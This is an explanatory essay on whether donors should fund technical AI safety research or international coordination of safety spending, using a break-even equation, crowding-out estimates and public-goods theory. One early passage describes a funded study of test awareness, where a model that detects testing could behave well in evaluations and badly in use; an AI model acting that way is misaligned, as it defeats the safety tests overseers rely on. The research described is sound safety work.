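# Funding AI safety research or funding international coordination of safety spending: how to compare the two

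## The two uses of a donor's money

A donor who wants to lower the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can fund technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. The donor can also fund work towards spending coordination, an arrangement by which several states or companies raise, pool or divide their spending on safety. A research grant pays for safety work directly, whereas a coordination grant pays for talks, studies and advice that may eventually lead governments and companies to spend far more on safety than the donor could, or may lead to nothing. Choosing between them means comparing the good that the next dollar would do in each use. Most of the concepts for this comparison come from the economics of public goods and charitable giving.

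### Technical safety research

Much of AI safety research is called alignment research. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute describes it as the search for ways to build AI that does what people intend, without harmful side effects and with people still in control. The worry is that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

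Funders support quite varied projects. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research institute, received a UK government grant that pays five researchers to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with that ability could behave well in tests and badly in use, which would make safety tests much less useful. Another British grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The Stanford optimiser's behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant pays to test it at a meaningful scale and find out whether the added predictability lets researchers steer training towards better-behaved models.

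Projects in this programme typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, according to the British government's notice for applicants, *The Alignment Project*. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, planned to give roughly $40 million in five months across 21 research areas. It offered to fund computing, projects of six to 24 months, academics starting a research group, and new organisations.

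A donation to safety research mainly buys people's time and computing time. The work may not produce a useful finding, and a finding lowers risk only if developers act on it. They may not use a new method if it carries a safety tax, meaning the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer.

### Forms of spending coordination

Under a spending floor, each party promises to spend at least a set share of its budget on safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, called for such a floor in a statement that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The scientists asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work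 in at least the same proportion. A company with a $3 billion AI R&D budget would have to spend at least $1 billion on safety. The floor's effect depends heavily on who decides what counts as safety, because the company could meet part of the target by relabelling work it already does. Relabelling lowers additionality, the share of the pledged money that the parties would not have spent without the agreement.

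In a matched pledge, one government promises to add, say, $50 million if another does the same, so neither risks paying alone. In a pooled fund, the parties pay into a common pot and choose projects together, as governments, companies and foundations do in the UK-led Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million. Cash in a common pot is easier to check than a budget share, although a member can still fund its contribution by cutting its other safety spending.

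Parties can also divide the work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, sets out research areas that experts broadly agree are valuable. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI site, puts the number of experts at over 100, from 11 countries. A list of priorities coordinates spending only once each country takes on and pays for part of it, relying on the others for the rest. The most demanding form of coordination is a joint laboratory with one budget and a common staff, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. Such a laboratory would probably also need access to advanced AI models, which rival states and companies have reasons to keep to themselves.

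### Spending and restraint

In restraint coordination, several states or companies agree to limit what they build or how fast they build it. In September 2026, American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that the proposal was poorly received in China. The companies that pay into the Alignment Project, by contrast, do not agree to any limit on their own models by doing so.

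A member of a spending agreement gives up money, while a member of a restraint agreement gives up a possible lead over its rivals and has to trust that they are not secretly pressing ahead. A spending agreement can also act as a restraint. If a company's research budget is fixed, a rule that one third must go to safety leaves less for making models more capable, which slows the company down somewhat.

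Much of the AI diplomacy of 2026 fits neither category. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in November and the Dutch government published, covers model evaluation, accountability and incident reporting, but sets no sum or budget share for safety. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported an earlier appeal by leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, for compulsory testing before release. Neither the United States nor China signed that appeal. Such rules can still raise safety spending indirectly, because somebody has to pay for the tests, and the increase depends on how thorough the tests must be.

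### What a donor can buy towards an agreement

Donors cannot buy an agreement between governments, but they can fund some of the inputs to one. The best known is the Track II dialogue, an unofficial meeting of experts from rival countries, often funded by a foundation. Participants look for recommendations that both sides could accept, and governments sometimes use the meetings to test ideas at low risk.

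NPR gives an example from outside AI. Military talks between the United States and China broke off in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, recalled that American officials used Track II meetings to try out ideas for resuming the talks, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. In 2023 the two presidents agreed to restart the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, likewise credits years of informal dialogue for the agreement a year later that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Beran and Shanahan both took part in the processes they describe, so their accounts are better evidence of how Track II works than of how much difference it made. Neither agreement required anyone to spend money on safety. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies,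 which runs such dialogues, told NPR that they can gain time and lay groundwork but need some support from both governments.

They also take patience. One participant interviewed in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) had spent seven years in a single dialogue on AI and national security.

A related use of a donor's money is bringing scientists together to produce a public statement. The Berggruen Institute and the Safe AI Forum organised the third IDAIS meeting in 2024. On the organisers' own page, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the Tsinghua professor Ya-Qin Zhang credits the dialogues with supplying a reference for policy in many countries, including China. He names no particular policy, so the claim is hard to check.

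Donors can also pay for policy research, such as work on how an agreement might define safety spending or audit it. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance invited research in that wider field. Donors can also pay for advisers to officials who lack technical staff, or put seed money into a pooled fund in the hope that governments will follow. The pooled fund has an unusual advantage, because the money pays for research even if no government joins.

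### Why safety may be short of money

Work that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe benefits every country, even those that paid nothing for it. Economists call this a global public good, and each country is tempted to let others pay for it. Suppose a safety method costs $100 million to develop and is worth $40 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $300 million, but any country that paid for it alone would lose $60 million. The basic case for coordinating spending is that if all ten split the cost, each would pay $10 million and come out $30 million ahead.

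Public goods differ in how individual efforts combine. The level of a best-shot good depends on the largest single effort, as when one country deflects an asteroid for everyone, while that of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest, as in eradicating a disease. AI safety has features of both, because a safety method only has to be discovered once if it is published, but one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster.

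The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) calls the reduction of catastrophic risk a global public good, and an intergenerational one because later generations would also suffer from a catastrophe. It argues from incentives that markets and governments are likely to leave such work "severely underprovided", but doesn't estimate the shortfall. The argument applies to pandemics and nuclear war as much as to AI. The scientists who signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) used the same term for AI safety specifically.

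The agenda also lists as open questions how far a gift to a cause displaces other funders' money and what mechanisms could coordinate donors who disagree. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good, closed at the end of July 2025.

### The next dollar and the counterfactual

Where a donor should give depends on marginal value, the good that the next dollar does, and not only on whether the work is underprovided. Marginal value can differ from the average good that all dollars so far have done. For example, the UK AI Security Institute chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. If the reviewers ranked the applications well, a donor who adds money to the fund pays for the 61st project, which is likely to be less promising than the typical project among the first 60.

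The value of an extra dollar can fall quickly when money arrives faster than people who can use it. EA Funds, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, expects a large inflow of philanthropic money and thinks the field has too few organisations to absorb it. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that the largest funder alone will increase its giving from about $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026. EA Funds is backing new and risky projects early so that later money can be put to use. Donor size also matters. The Global Priorities Institute points out that a small donor may do best by giving everything to the most promising option, whereas a large foundation usually spreads its grants because returns diminish and it learns from new kinds of grant.

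An average is of little use for judging coordination work, because an agreement either happens or doesn't, and most meetings have no visible effect. The value of the next dollar is the amount it adds to the probability of an agreement, multiplied by the good the agreement would do. The break-even probability is the smallest such increase that makes coordination work as valuable as direct research funding.

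Judging either use of money also requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the gift. If a donor gives a laboratory $1 million and a government then withdraws $600,000 it had planned to give the laboratory, spending on safety research grows by only $400,000. Economists call this fall in other people's spending crowding out. The opposite effect, crowding in, occurs when the gift leads others to add money.

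The counterfactual is harder to establish for diplomacy. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the two governments agreed at a September summit to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. A week before the summit, experts had told NPR that the leaders were unlikely to change the two countries' mistrust over AI, even as Track II talks flourished. A foundation that paid for some of those talks would struggle to show that they contributed to the agreement, because both governments had their own reasons to want a channel and nobody can observe what the summit would have produced without the talks.

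### Work that belongs to both categories

Some grants fund technical research and coordination at once. The clearest case is research on verification, meaning ways for a state to check what a developer or another state claims about the safety of an AI system. IT-Online reported that scientists at an IDAIS meeting asked for such research and wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund it, so that no single sponsor could cast doubt on the results. A verification grant pays for engineers, like any other research grant. Part of its value does not depend on diplomacy, because regulators and outside auditors could use the same tools within one country. The rest depends on how likely it is that states want an agreement and lack only a way to check one another. A donor comparing the two uses of money has to keep these parts separate to avoid counting the same benefit on both sides.

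To compare the two uses, the donor would need to know four things. For research, they are how much the next grant would contribute to methods that developers go on to use, and how much of other funders' money it would displace. For coordination, they are how much a grant would change the odds of an agreement, and how much safety spending the agreement would add beyond what its members had already planned.

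## The comparison as an equation

A donor can put the four things they need to know into one equation and solve it for the break-even probability. Grant-makers often do rough calculations of this kind. Staff in Open Philanthropy's global health programme, for example, compare a grant's expected benefits with its costs in what they call back-of-the-envelope calculations. These often contain dozens of assumptions, but the simplest comparison of research with coordination needs only five numbers.

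### Deriving the break-even probability

Suppose a donor gives D dollars to safety research, and let c be the crowding out for each dollar given. The gift then adds

D × (1 − c)

dollars of research. If the gift draws in other money, c is negative and research grows by more than D.

If the donor spends the same D on coordination, more research follows only if governments or companies reach an agreement. Let Δp be the rise in the chance of an agreement that the gift causes, and ΔS the money that the parties pledge under it. A pledged dollar counts in full only if it is additional and the parties spend it as well as the donor would. The letter q stands for the share of the pledge that counts. If half the money is additional, and each of those dollars buys a fifth as much useful research as the donor's own, q is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The expected gain in research is

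Δp × q × ΔS.

Multiplying either amount by v, the fall in risk that one dollar of research brings, turns it into good done. Coordination is the better use of the money when

v × Δp × q × ΔS > v × D × (1 − c).

Since v is on both sides, it cancels. The two uses are equally good when

Δp = D × (1 − c) / (q × ΔS),

and this value of Δp is the break-even probability. One donor may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, and they can still agree on which use of money is better.

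The cancellation fails when a dollar of research is worth more on one side than on the other. This happens if the pledge is so large that its last dollars go to weak projects, or if it pays out years after a direct grant would have. The cancellation also fails if an agreement changes the risk other than through research, such as by slowing AI development, because the donor then has to compare that change with the value of research. A donor who is also considering malaria nets needs to know v, because the equation only ranks research against coordination and doesn't show whether either is worth funding.

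The terms may also depend on one another. Governments are probably most willing to sign an agreement after a frightening accident, but they would then have raised their safety spending anyway. Because q would be low when an agreement was most likely, multiplying an average Δp by an average q would overstate the value of coordination.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a donor has $10 million and crowding out is 0.2, so direct funding adds $8 million of research. The agreement would pledge $5 billion, half of which would count, so it would add $2.5 billion. The break-even increase in the probability of an agreement is therefore 8 / 2,500, or 0.32 percentage points. If the chance of an agreement was 10% without the gift, the gift would have to raise it to 10.32%.

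The break-even probability is proportional to 1 − c and inversely proportional to q, so cutting q to a fifth raises it fivefold:

| Crowding out | Break-even if q = 0.5 | Break-even if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.56 (other funders offset over half the gift) | 0.18 points | 0.88 points |
| c = 0.2 | 0.32 points | 1.6 points |
| c = −0.5 (other funders add 50 cents per dollar) | 0.60 points | 3.0 points |

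The 0.56 comes from malaria funding. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimates c from the chance that another funder would step in and the good that funder's money would otherwise do. *The fungibility question* (GiveWell, 2024) puts the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would replace GiveWell's grant for preventive medicine at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. GiveWell estimates that the funder's money does about 14% as much good in its other uses, so a displaced dollar loses 86% of its value. Multiplying the chance by this loss gives a c of about 0.17 in Sokoto and 0.56 in Togo. Partly for this reason, GiveWell rates the programme at about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo.

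When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a GiveWell employee replied that they were necessarily subjective guesses. GiveWell has occasionally checked whether programmes it declined to fund found money elsewhere, and AI safety funders could do the same fairly easily. Experiments and natural experiments on giving measure crowding out more directly.

A negative c makes research funding more attractive, so coordination has to achieve more to match it. In an invented example, GiveWell pays $20 million for a treatment programme and a drug company responds by donating $3 million of medicine, so c is −0.15. The donor should subtract whatever good the company's $3 million would have done otherwise.

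The bar in the worked example is low mostly because the agreement pledges $500 for every dollar the donor spends. Such high leverage should make a donor suspicious. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging the donor. Governments willing to pledge $5 billion may well have wanted an agreement already, in which case a foundation that pays for the talks mainly saves them that expense. The record of past pledges is the best guide to how low q can fall.

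### Evidence on changing the odds

There is little evidence on how much money changes the odds of a political decision, so we can't assume that a third of a percentage point is easy to achieve. The most careful estimate comes from a study of lobbying in the US Congress, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. Kang (2015) tracked 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007–2008, of which 45 became law. Lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing lobbies cancelled out about 20% of each other's direct effects. A single group with no rivals would have had to spend $3 million or more to change the probability by 1.2 percentage points.

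The lobbying was still profitable, with average returns of 137% to 152%. A policy was worth over $500 million on average to an interested group, and 1.2% of that is $6 million, twice what the lobbying cost. The argument for coordination work has the same form, a small change in probability multiplied by a very large sum.

But Kang's figures cannot simply replace Δp. Disclosure reports give a group's total lobbying budget but not its spending on each policy. Kang estimated the split by assuming that each group spends on a policy until the last dollar only just pays for itself, so any error in that assumption affects the estimates. The study also covers only policies that had already reached Congress. Lobbying may affect which proposals get that far, as Kang (2015) notes in a summary for a London School of Economics blog, but the study does not measure this. An international agreement needs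 the consent of several governments, which probably makes each percentage point more expensive.

Opponents can also lower the odds. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied lobbying over the Waxman–Markey climate bill, a proposed American cap-and-trade law. According to emLab, Meng's research group, opponents lobbied more effectively than supporters, and the combined lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. That effect is 260 times Kang's average, probably in part because Kang's sample includes hundreds of minor provisions and Waxman–Markey was a major bill with large sums at stake. A spending floor that costs AI companies money could provoke similar opposition.

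Philanthropy has no estimate as good as these. Coefficient Giving's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* reports that the scholars its staff consulted knew of no systematic study of the return on gifts meant to change policy. The largest claimed successes were generally the hardest to assess. Case studies tend to cover campaigns that won, so they are a poor guide to the average Δp.

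### Diminishing returns

So far the equation counts the last dollar spent under the agreement as doing as much good as the first, although researchers and good ideas are limited. A common alternative is logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Owen Cotton-Barratt derives this rule from how widely the problems in a field vary in cost. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. The first batch costs $10 million in total, the next $100 million and the last $1 billion. If hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, each batch does about the same good, so each tenfold rise in spending buys about the same benefit. The argument also requires that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If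 AI safety depends on one breakthrough, the returns would come in a jump.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, reports support for the rule in several kinds of data, including drug approvals and historical research progress. The rule works worst near the beginning and end of a field. It can also overstate how fast returns fall. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, researchers work on 100 problems in parallel, and doubling the total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, where the logarithmic rule predicts 2. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this gap is an artefact, because the simulated field runs out of problems, while real fields tend to find new ones.

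Suppose the world already spends S on comparable safety research and an agreement triples that. On a straight line, the extra 2S is worth two units, where a unit is the value of S dollars spent at today's rate of return. With logarithmic returns it is worth ln 3, or about 1.1 units. A straight line therefore overstates the benefit by about 80%. In general, an agreement that adds q × ΔS is worth

S × ln(1 + q × ΔS / S)

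dollars at today's rate of return. If S is $1.25 billion, the $2.5 billion in the worked example triples spending and is worth about $1.37 billion, which raises the break-even probability from 0.32 to 0.58 points. If S is only $250 million, the same pledge multiplies spending by eleven and is worth about $600 million, and the break-even probability is 1.3 points. The smaller the field, the less a sudden flood of money can achieve per dollar.

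### Delay

Research can start within months of a grant, but an agreement takes years to negotiate, and its members then need budgets and staff. Money that arrives after the dangerous period is worth little, so the donor should multiply the pledge by w, the value of a dollar when it arrives relative to a dollar today. If there is a 20% chance each year that the period in which research could help ends, and the agreement pays out after five years, then w is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. In the original example, without diminishing returns, the break-even probability triples to 0.98 percentage points.

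People disagree about w. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay, argues firmly for spending early. It says a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because political opportunities pass and new organisations need years to earn policymakers' trust. This argument favours early funding of every kind, including funding for coordination, but counts against an agreement that starts paying in 2031.

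In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues nearly the opposite. He thinks philanthropists should save most of their money for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply. He expects AI to replace human labour then, so organisations could grow without hiring. If that is right, w could be above 1, and a pledge that pays out in five years might buy more research than the same sum today. MacAskill also worries that the argument may fail, because learning to spend well may require real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up. A government programme would face that problem at least as much as a foundation would.

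### Bad agreements and the effects of talks

An agreement can do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that poorly implemented pauses in AI development could do more harm than good. A pause is restraint coordination, and a spending agreement restricts its members less, but it carries other risks. Companies could cite relabelled research as proof of safety, and governments that had paid their share might delay stricter rules.

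Let h be this harm, measured as the amount of research that would offset it. If h is $1 billion in the original example, the agreement is worth $1.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 0.32 to 0.53 points. If h is above $2.5 billion, no rise in the chance of an agreement can justify the grant, because the agreement would do more harm than good.

Talks can matter even if they fail. They may reassure rivals and slow a race, or convince officials that AI is a strategic prize and speed one up. Let e be the value of such effects, again in dollars of research, and negative if they are harmful. These effects occur whether or not anyone signs, so the donor does not multiply e by Δp, and a tiny effect can outweigh everything else. For example, if the world spends $1 billion a year on safety research, delaying the arrival of dangerous AI by three days allows about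 $8 million more research beforehand, which is as much as the $10 million research grant adds. Talks that sped up development by three days would double the break-even probability to 0.64 points. Nobody can measure an effect of a few days, so a donor has to estimate e mainly from theories of how races work.

With every complication included, the break-even probability is

Δp = [D × (1 − c) − e] / [w × S × ln(1 + q × ΔS / S) − h].

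If S is $1.25 billion, w is 0.33, and h and e are zero, the break-even probability is about 1.8 points when q is 0.5 and about 5.8 points when q is 0.1. The higher figure is about 18 times the first answer of 0.32, and none of the changes needed an extreme assumption.

### How a spending model went wrong

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most ambitious attempt to quantify such choices. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI development, and how much to invest. The chance of a good outcome rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence build up. A computer searches for the spending schedule that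 makes a good outcome most likely.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital each year, should spend between 5% and 35%. The top figure applies if safety is hard and AGI is likely to arrive by about 2030. Their model divides the money between research and influence, which includes personal connections and policy work, so it also touches on the choice between research and coordination. In most runs the split was about even. But when Cook and Corlouer assumed that research and influence could fully replace each other, nearly all the money went to research, which was cheaper under their inputs. The split therefore depends heavily on how far one can replace the other, which is a guess.

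The model also shows how returns diminish as the funder's capital grows. With the starting capital of about $4 billion, the discounted chance of success is 0.317. Ten per cent more money raises it to 0.332, and ten times the money raises it to 0.668. For ten times the money, a straight line through the first two points gives a chance of about 1.7, which is impossible, while a logarithmic curve through them gives about 0.68. The model's returns are therefore close to logarithmic over this range. Below it, the S-shaped curve can make the chance of success rise more than proportionally with money, because a funder with little money may never reach the steep part of the curve.

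Even the main results vary within the text. For a hard problem and AGI in 2050, the text gives the best spending rate as about 6.5% in one passage, 5% in another and 9% in a third. In the middle scenario, the gain over spending a steady 4% a year is about 30% in the discussion but 14.9% in a table, which labels its figures a lower bound.

The economist Phil Trammell then found a deeper error. The model includes a "fire alarm", a moment when funders learn that AGI is close and can spend what they have left. Trammell pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm, compared with spending before it, depended on the units of money, because the model raises spending to a different power in each period. If the powers are 0.3 before the alarm and 0.4 after it, a million dollars written as 1 (million) gives 1 in both periods. Written as 1,000,000 dollars, it gives about 63 before and 251 after,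 so late spending looks about four times as good. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, but later called the implementation "subtly problematic" and had not computed corrected results.

Trammell also doubted that all funders could safely be treated as one, because each funder's best choice depends on what the others do. Cook thought the simplification was good enough because AI safety funders share a goal. The break-even equation has a milder form of the same weakness, since it combines all the reactions of other funders in c.

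Another model of the same problem, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, sets spending once a decade and assigns value to money left over after AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance of success, so has less reason to save. Modellers who agree on all the facts about AI can therefore still recommend different spending rates.

### Small and large donors

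A $100,000 gift is too small to change the rate of return on either research or coordination. In the original example, the break-even probability for this gift is 0.0032 percentage points, a hundredth of the figure for $10 million. If the donor thinks coordination would do better than break even, the whole gift should go to coordination, and otherwise to research, because splitting it would move part of the money to the worse option. The gift will almost certainly not decide whether an agreement happens, but the expected value per dollar is the same.

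A donor with $1 billion cannot reason this way. By the simple formula, the gift would have to raise the chance of an agreement by 32 percentage points, and the hundredth $10 million spent on talks would surely do less than the first. Returns to research also fall as spending grows. With S at $1.25 billion, such a gift adds $800 million to research, which does as much good as about $620 million would at today's rate of return. The large donor should fund both uses until the last dollar in each does equal good. The Global Priorities Institute lists how widely to spread funding as an open question.

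A donor's size also affects crowding out. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy dominate the field's funding. If a small donor pays for a project that one of them would have funded next month, c is close to 1, unless the large funder's money goes to something nearly as good. Small donors do better when they support work that large funders cannot or will not fund. The essay's examples include lobbying, which American tax rules restrict for tax-deductible gifts, and watchdogs that must stay independent of AI companies. Small donors can also seed organisations that large funders later expand, which makes c negative. Forethought's episode adds that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

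### The terms and the evidence

Different kinds of evidence bear on different terms, and a precise figure for one cannot make up for a wild guess at another.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| c | Share of a research gift that other funders offset; negative if they add money | Experiments on giving; checks on whether rejected projects found other funders |
| Δp | Rise in the chance of an agreement that the gift causes | Lobbying studies; histories of negotiations; expert judgement |
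| ΔS | Money pledged under the agreement | Past international pledges; government and company budgets |
| q | Share of the pledge that is additional and well spent | Comparisons of pledges with earlier budgets and actual payments; audits |
| S | Existing spending on comparable safety research | Funding data |
| w | Value of a dollar on arrival relative to a dollar today | Forecasts of AI progress; delays in past agreements |
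| h | Harm done by a bad agreement | Theory; the record of agreements that failed or backfired |
| e | Effect of the talks themselves, including on the speed of development | Models of technology races; accounts of past dialogues |
| v | Fall in risk per dollar of research; needed only when it does not cancel | Calibrated cost-benefit studies |

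## Theory: safety research as a global public good

Two terms in the break-even equation, the crowding out c and the money ΔS that an agreement brings in, depend on how governments react to other people's spending. Economists study such reactions with a standard model of public goods. Published safety research fits this model well because nobody can stop others from using the research, and it does not run out with use.

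### The model with identical countries

In the simplest version, n identical countries together spend S on safety research. Each country gets a benefit of B ln(S) dollars from the total, but pays only for its own spending s. Its payoff is

B ln(S) − s.

With these logarithmic returns, each doubling of total spending is worth about 0.69 × B to a country.

A country keeps adding money as long as the next dollar brings it more than a dollar's worth of safety. The next dollar is worth B/S to it, so it stops when B/S = 1. Without coordination, total spending is therefore

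S = B.

But all n countries benefit from that dollar, so it is worth nB/S to the world. The world does best when this equals 1, which gives

S = nB.

With five countries and a B of $2 billion, uncoordinated spending is $2 billion and the best total is $10 billion. At $2 billion, the last dollar is worth $1 to the country that spends it and $5 to the five countries together. If they agreed to spend $10 billion in equal shares, each country would spend $2 billion instead of $0.4 billion and gain $2 billion × ln 5, or about $3.2 billion, in added benefit, leaving it about $1.6 billion better off.

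The gap widens as more countries are involved. Varian derives the same conditions in *System Reliability and Free Riding* for computer systems that many people maintain. As the group grows, the best total rises but the uncoordinated total stays the same. Without coordination, ten countries would still spend $2 billion in total, while the best total would be $20 billion.

Companies face similar incentives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied, because it has large upfront costs and rivals share in the results. It also argues that a government could coordinate spending by making AI companies insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research.

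### A gift when governments are already paying

Now suppose a foundation gives $0.5 billion to safety research. Governments still stop spending when B/S = 1, but S now includes the gift. They cut their own spending from $2 billion to $1.5 billion, so the total stays at $2 billion and the gift pays for no extra research. In the break-even equation, c is 1, so the break-even probability is zero, and any rise in the chance of a useful agreement beats direct funding.

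If companies and charities already spend $2.5 billion, another dollar is worth only 80 cents to any one government, so no government contributes. The foundation's gift then raises the total from $2.5 billion to $3 billion, and c is 0 because governments have no spending to cut. In the earlier example of a $10 million donor, the break-even probability would be 0.4 percentage points.

The theory's central result for a donor is that the same gift can add nothing to total spending or add its full amount, depending on whether governments are paying for the same work. A very large gift can partly replace government spending and partly add to the total. If the five governments spend $2 billion and a donor gives $3 billion, the first $2 billion replaces all their spending and the last $1 billion is new.

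A donor can avoid the offset by matching government spending instead of giving outright. If the foundation adds 25 cents to every dollar that governments spend, a government's dollar buys $1.25 of research, and governments stop when 1.25 × B/S = 1. The total rises to $2.5 billion, of which governments pay $2 billion and the foundation $0.5 billion. The foundation spends the same amount as before, but now all of it is additional. This fails if governments expect the foundation to pay regardless of what they spend. The governments could also match one another. If each knows that the other four will each match its next dollar, they will keep spending until the total reaches $10 billion.

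### The neutrality theorem and its assumptions

The full offset is a case of a more general result. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr 1983) proves that moving money between people who contribute to a public good does not change how much of it they provide in total. Those who gain income give more, those who lose income give less, and the changes cancel exactly, even if some contributors care about the good far more than others.

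The proof starts from the fact that a contributor's private consumption depends only on prices and on the total amount of the public good. Adding up everyone's budgets gives an equation in which private consumption plus the cost of the public good equals total income. Individual incomes do not appear in this equation, so the distribution of income cannot affect how much of the good is provided. The same reasoning implies that when a government taxes contributors to pay for the good, they cut their gifts dollar for dollar.

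The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Everyone whose income changes was already contributing, and nobody loses more than they were giving.
- Contributors take one another's gifts as fixed when they choose their own.
- They care about the total and not about who paid for it.
- There is only one public good.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalised the theorem and showed what happens when the first assumption fails. A large enough shift in wealth changes who contributes, and therefore the total. Money from outside the group also has some effect. If a foundation funds safety research with money it would otherwise have spent on museums, it makes the contributing governments slightly richer, and they may spend a little of the gain on safety. The B ln(S) model leaves out this income effect, so the offset is complete in that model.

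Governments can offset a donor's spending even when the donor chooses a research topic that differs from what they mostly fund. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the theorem and its extensions, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) describe how neutrality can spread across several public goods if some contributors pay for more than one. For example, if a donor funds interpretability, the study of how models work inside, a government that funds both interpretability and testing moves money to testing, and a second government that funds only testing then cuts its budget. The donor does better with a topic that no government funds and that is not a close substitute for one that a government funds.

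The assumption that contributors don't care who paid has drawn the most criticism. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, calls the theorem's predictions extreme and implausible. People also get what he calls a warm glow from their own giving, which somebody else's gift cannot replace. So when somebody else gives, they reduce their own giving by less than the amount of that gift.

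Governments may have their own versions of a warm glow. A national safety institute brings prestige and trains officials who can judge what AI companies tell them. Suppose each of the five governments also gets a benefit of $0.1 billion × ln(s) from its own spending. The uncoordinated total is then $2.5 billion. A $0.5 billion gift raises it to about $2.62 billion, so the gift adds roughly a quarter of its value to total spending, and c is about 0.76. If the benefit from own spending is four times as large, the gift adds slightly over half its value. With c at 0.76, the break-even probability in the $10 million example is about 0.1 points.

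Other changes to the model have different effects. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails, even among identical countries, if they take account of how their contributions affect prices. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors don't know one another's incomes, crowding out can be less or more than one-for-one. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine c. Experiments and natural experiments on giving mostly find partial crowding out.

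### Who would join an agreement

In this model, the $10 billion agreement is also hard to keep. A country that left would save its $2 billion share and lose only about $0.45 billion worth of safety, because the other four would then do best by spending $8 billion together. The remaining members could threaten to return to uncoordinated spending, which would leave the country worse off than if it had stayed. But doing so would also leave each of them about $1.2 billion worse off, so the country may not believe them.

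In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett treats this problem of credible punishment as a central reason treaties fail. The problem gets worse as more countries share the good, because punishing one of them hurts all the rest. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, since a spending agreement could start with the few countries that have leading developers.

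In the model, even a small difference between countries has a large effect. If costs are the same everywhere, the country with the largest B pays for all the research. Suppose B is $4 billion for one country, $2 billion for each of two others and $1 billion for each of the last two. The first country spends $4 billion, and at that level no other country gains enough from another dollar of research to justify paying for it. The best total is still $10 billion, the sum of the five Bs.

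Four of the five countries would refuse an agreement in which each pays in proportion to its benefit. The two countries with a B of $1 billion, which paid nothing before, would each pay $1 billion for extra safety worth about $0.92 billion to them. The two in the middle would lose about $0.17 billion each. The largest would gain about $3.7 billion, so it could easily compensate the other four. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) find more generally that every country gains from proportional sharing if incomes are not too unequal or if there are many countries. How to divide the cost may be the most useful topic for a donor who funds work on an agreement.

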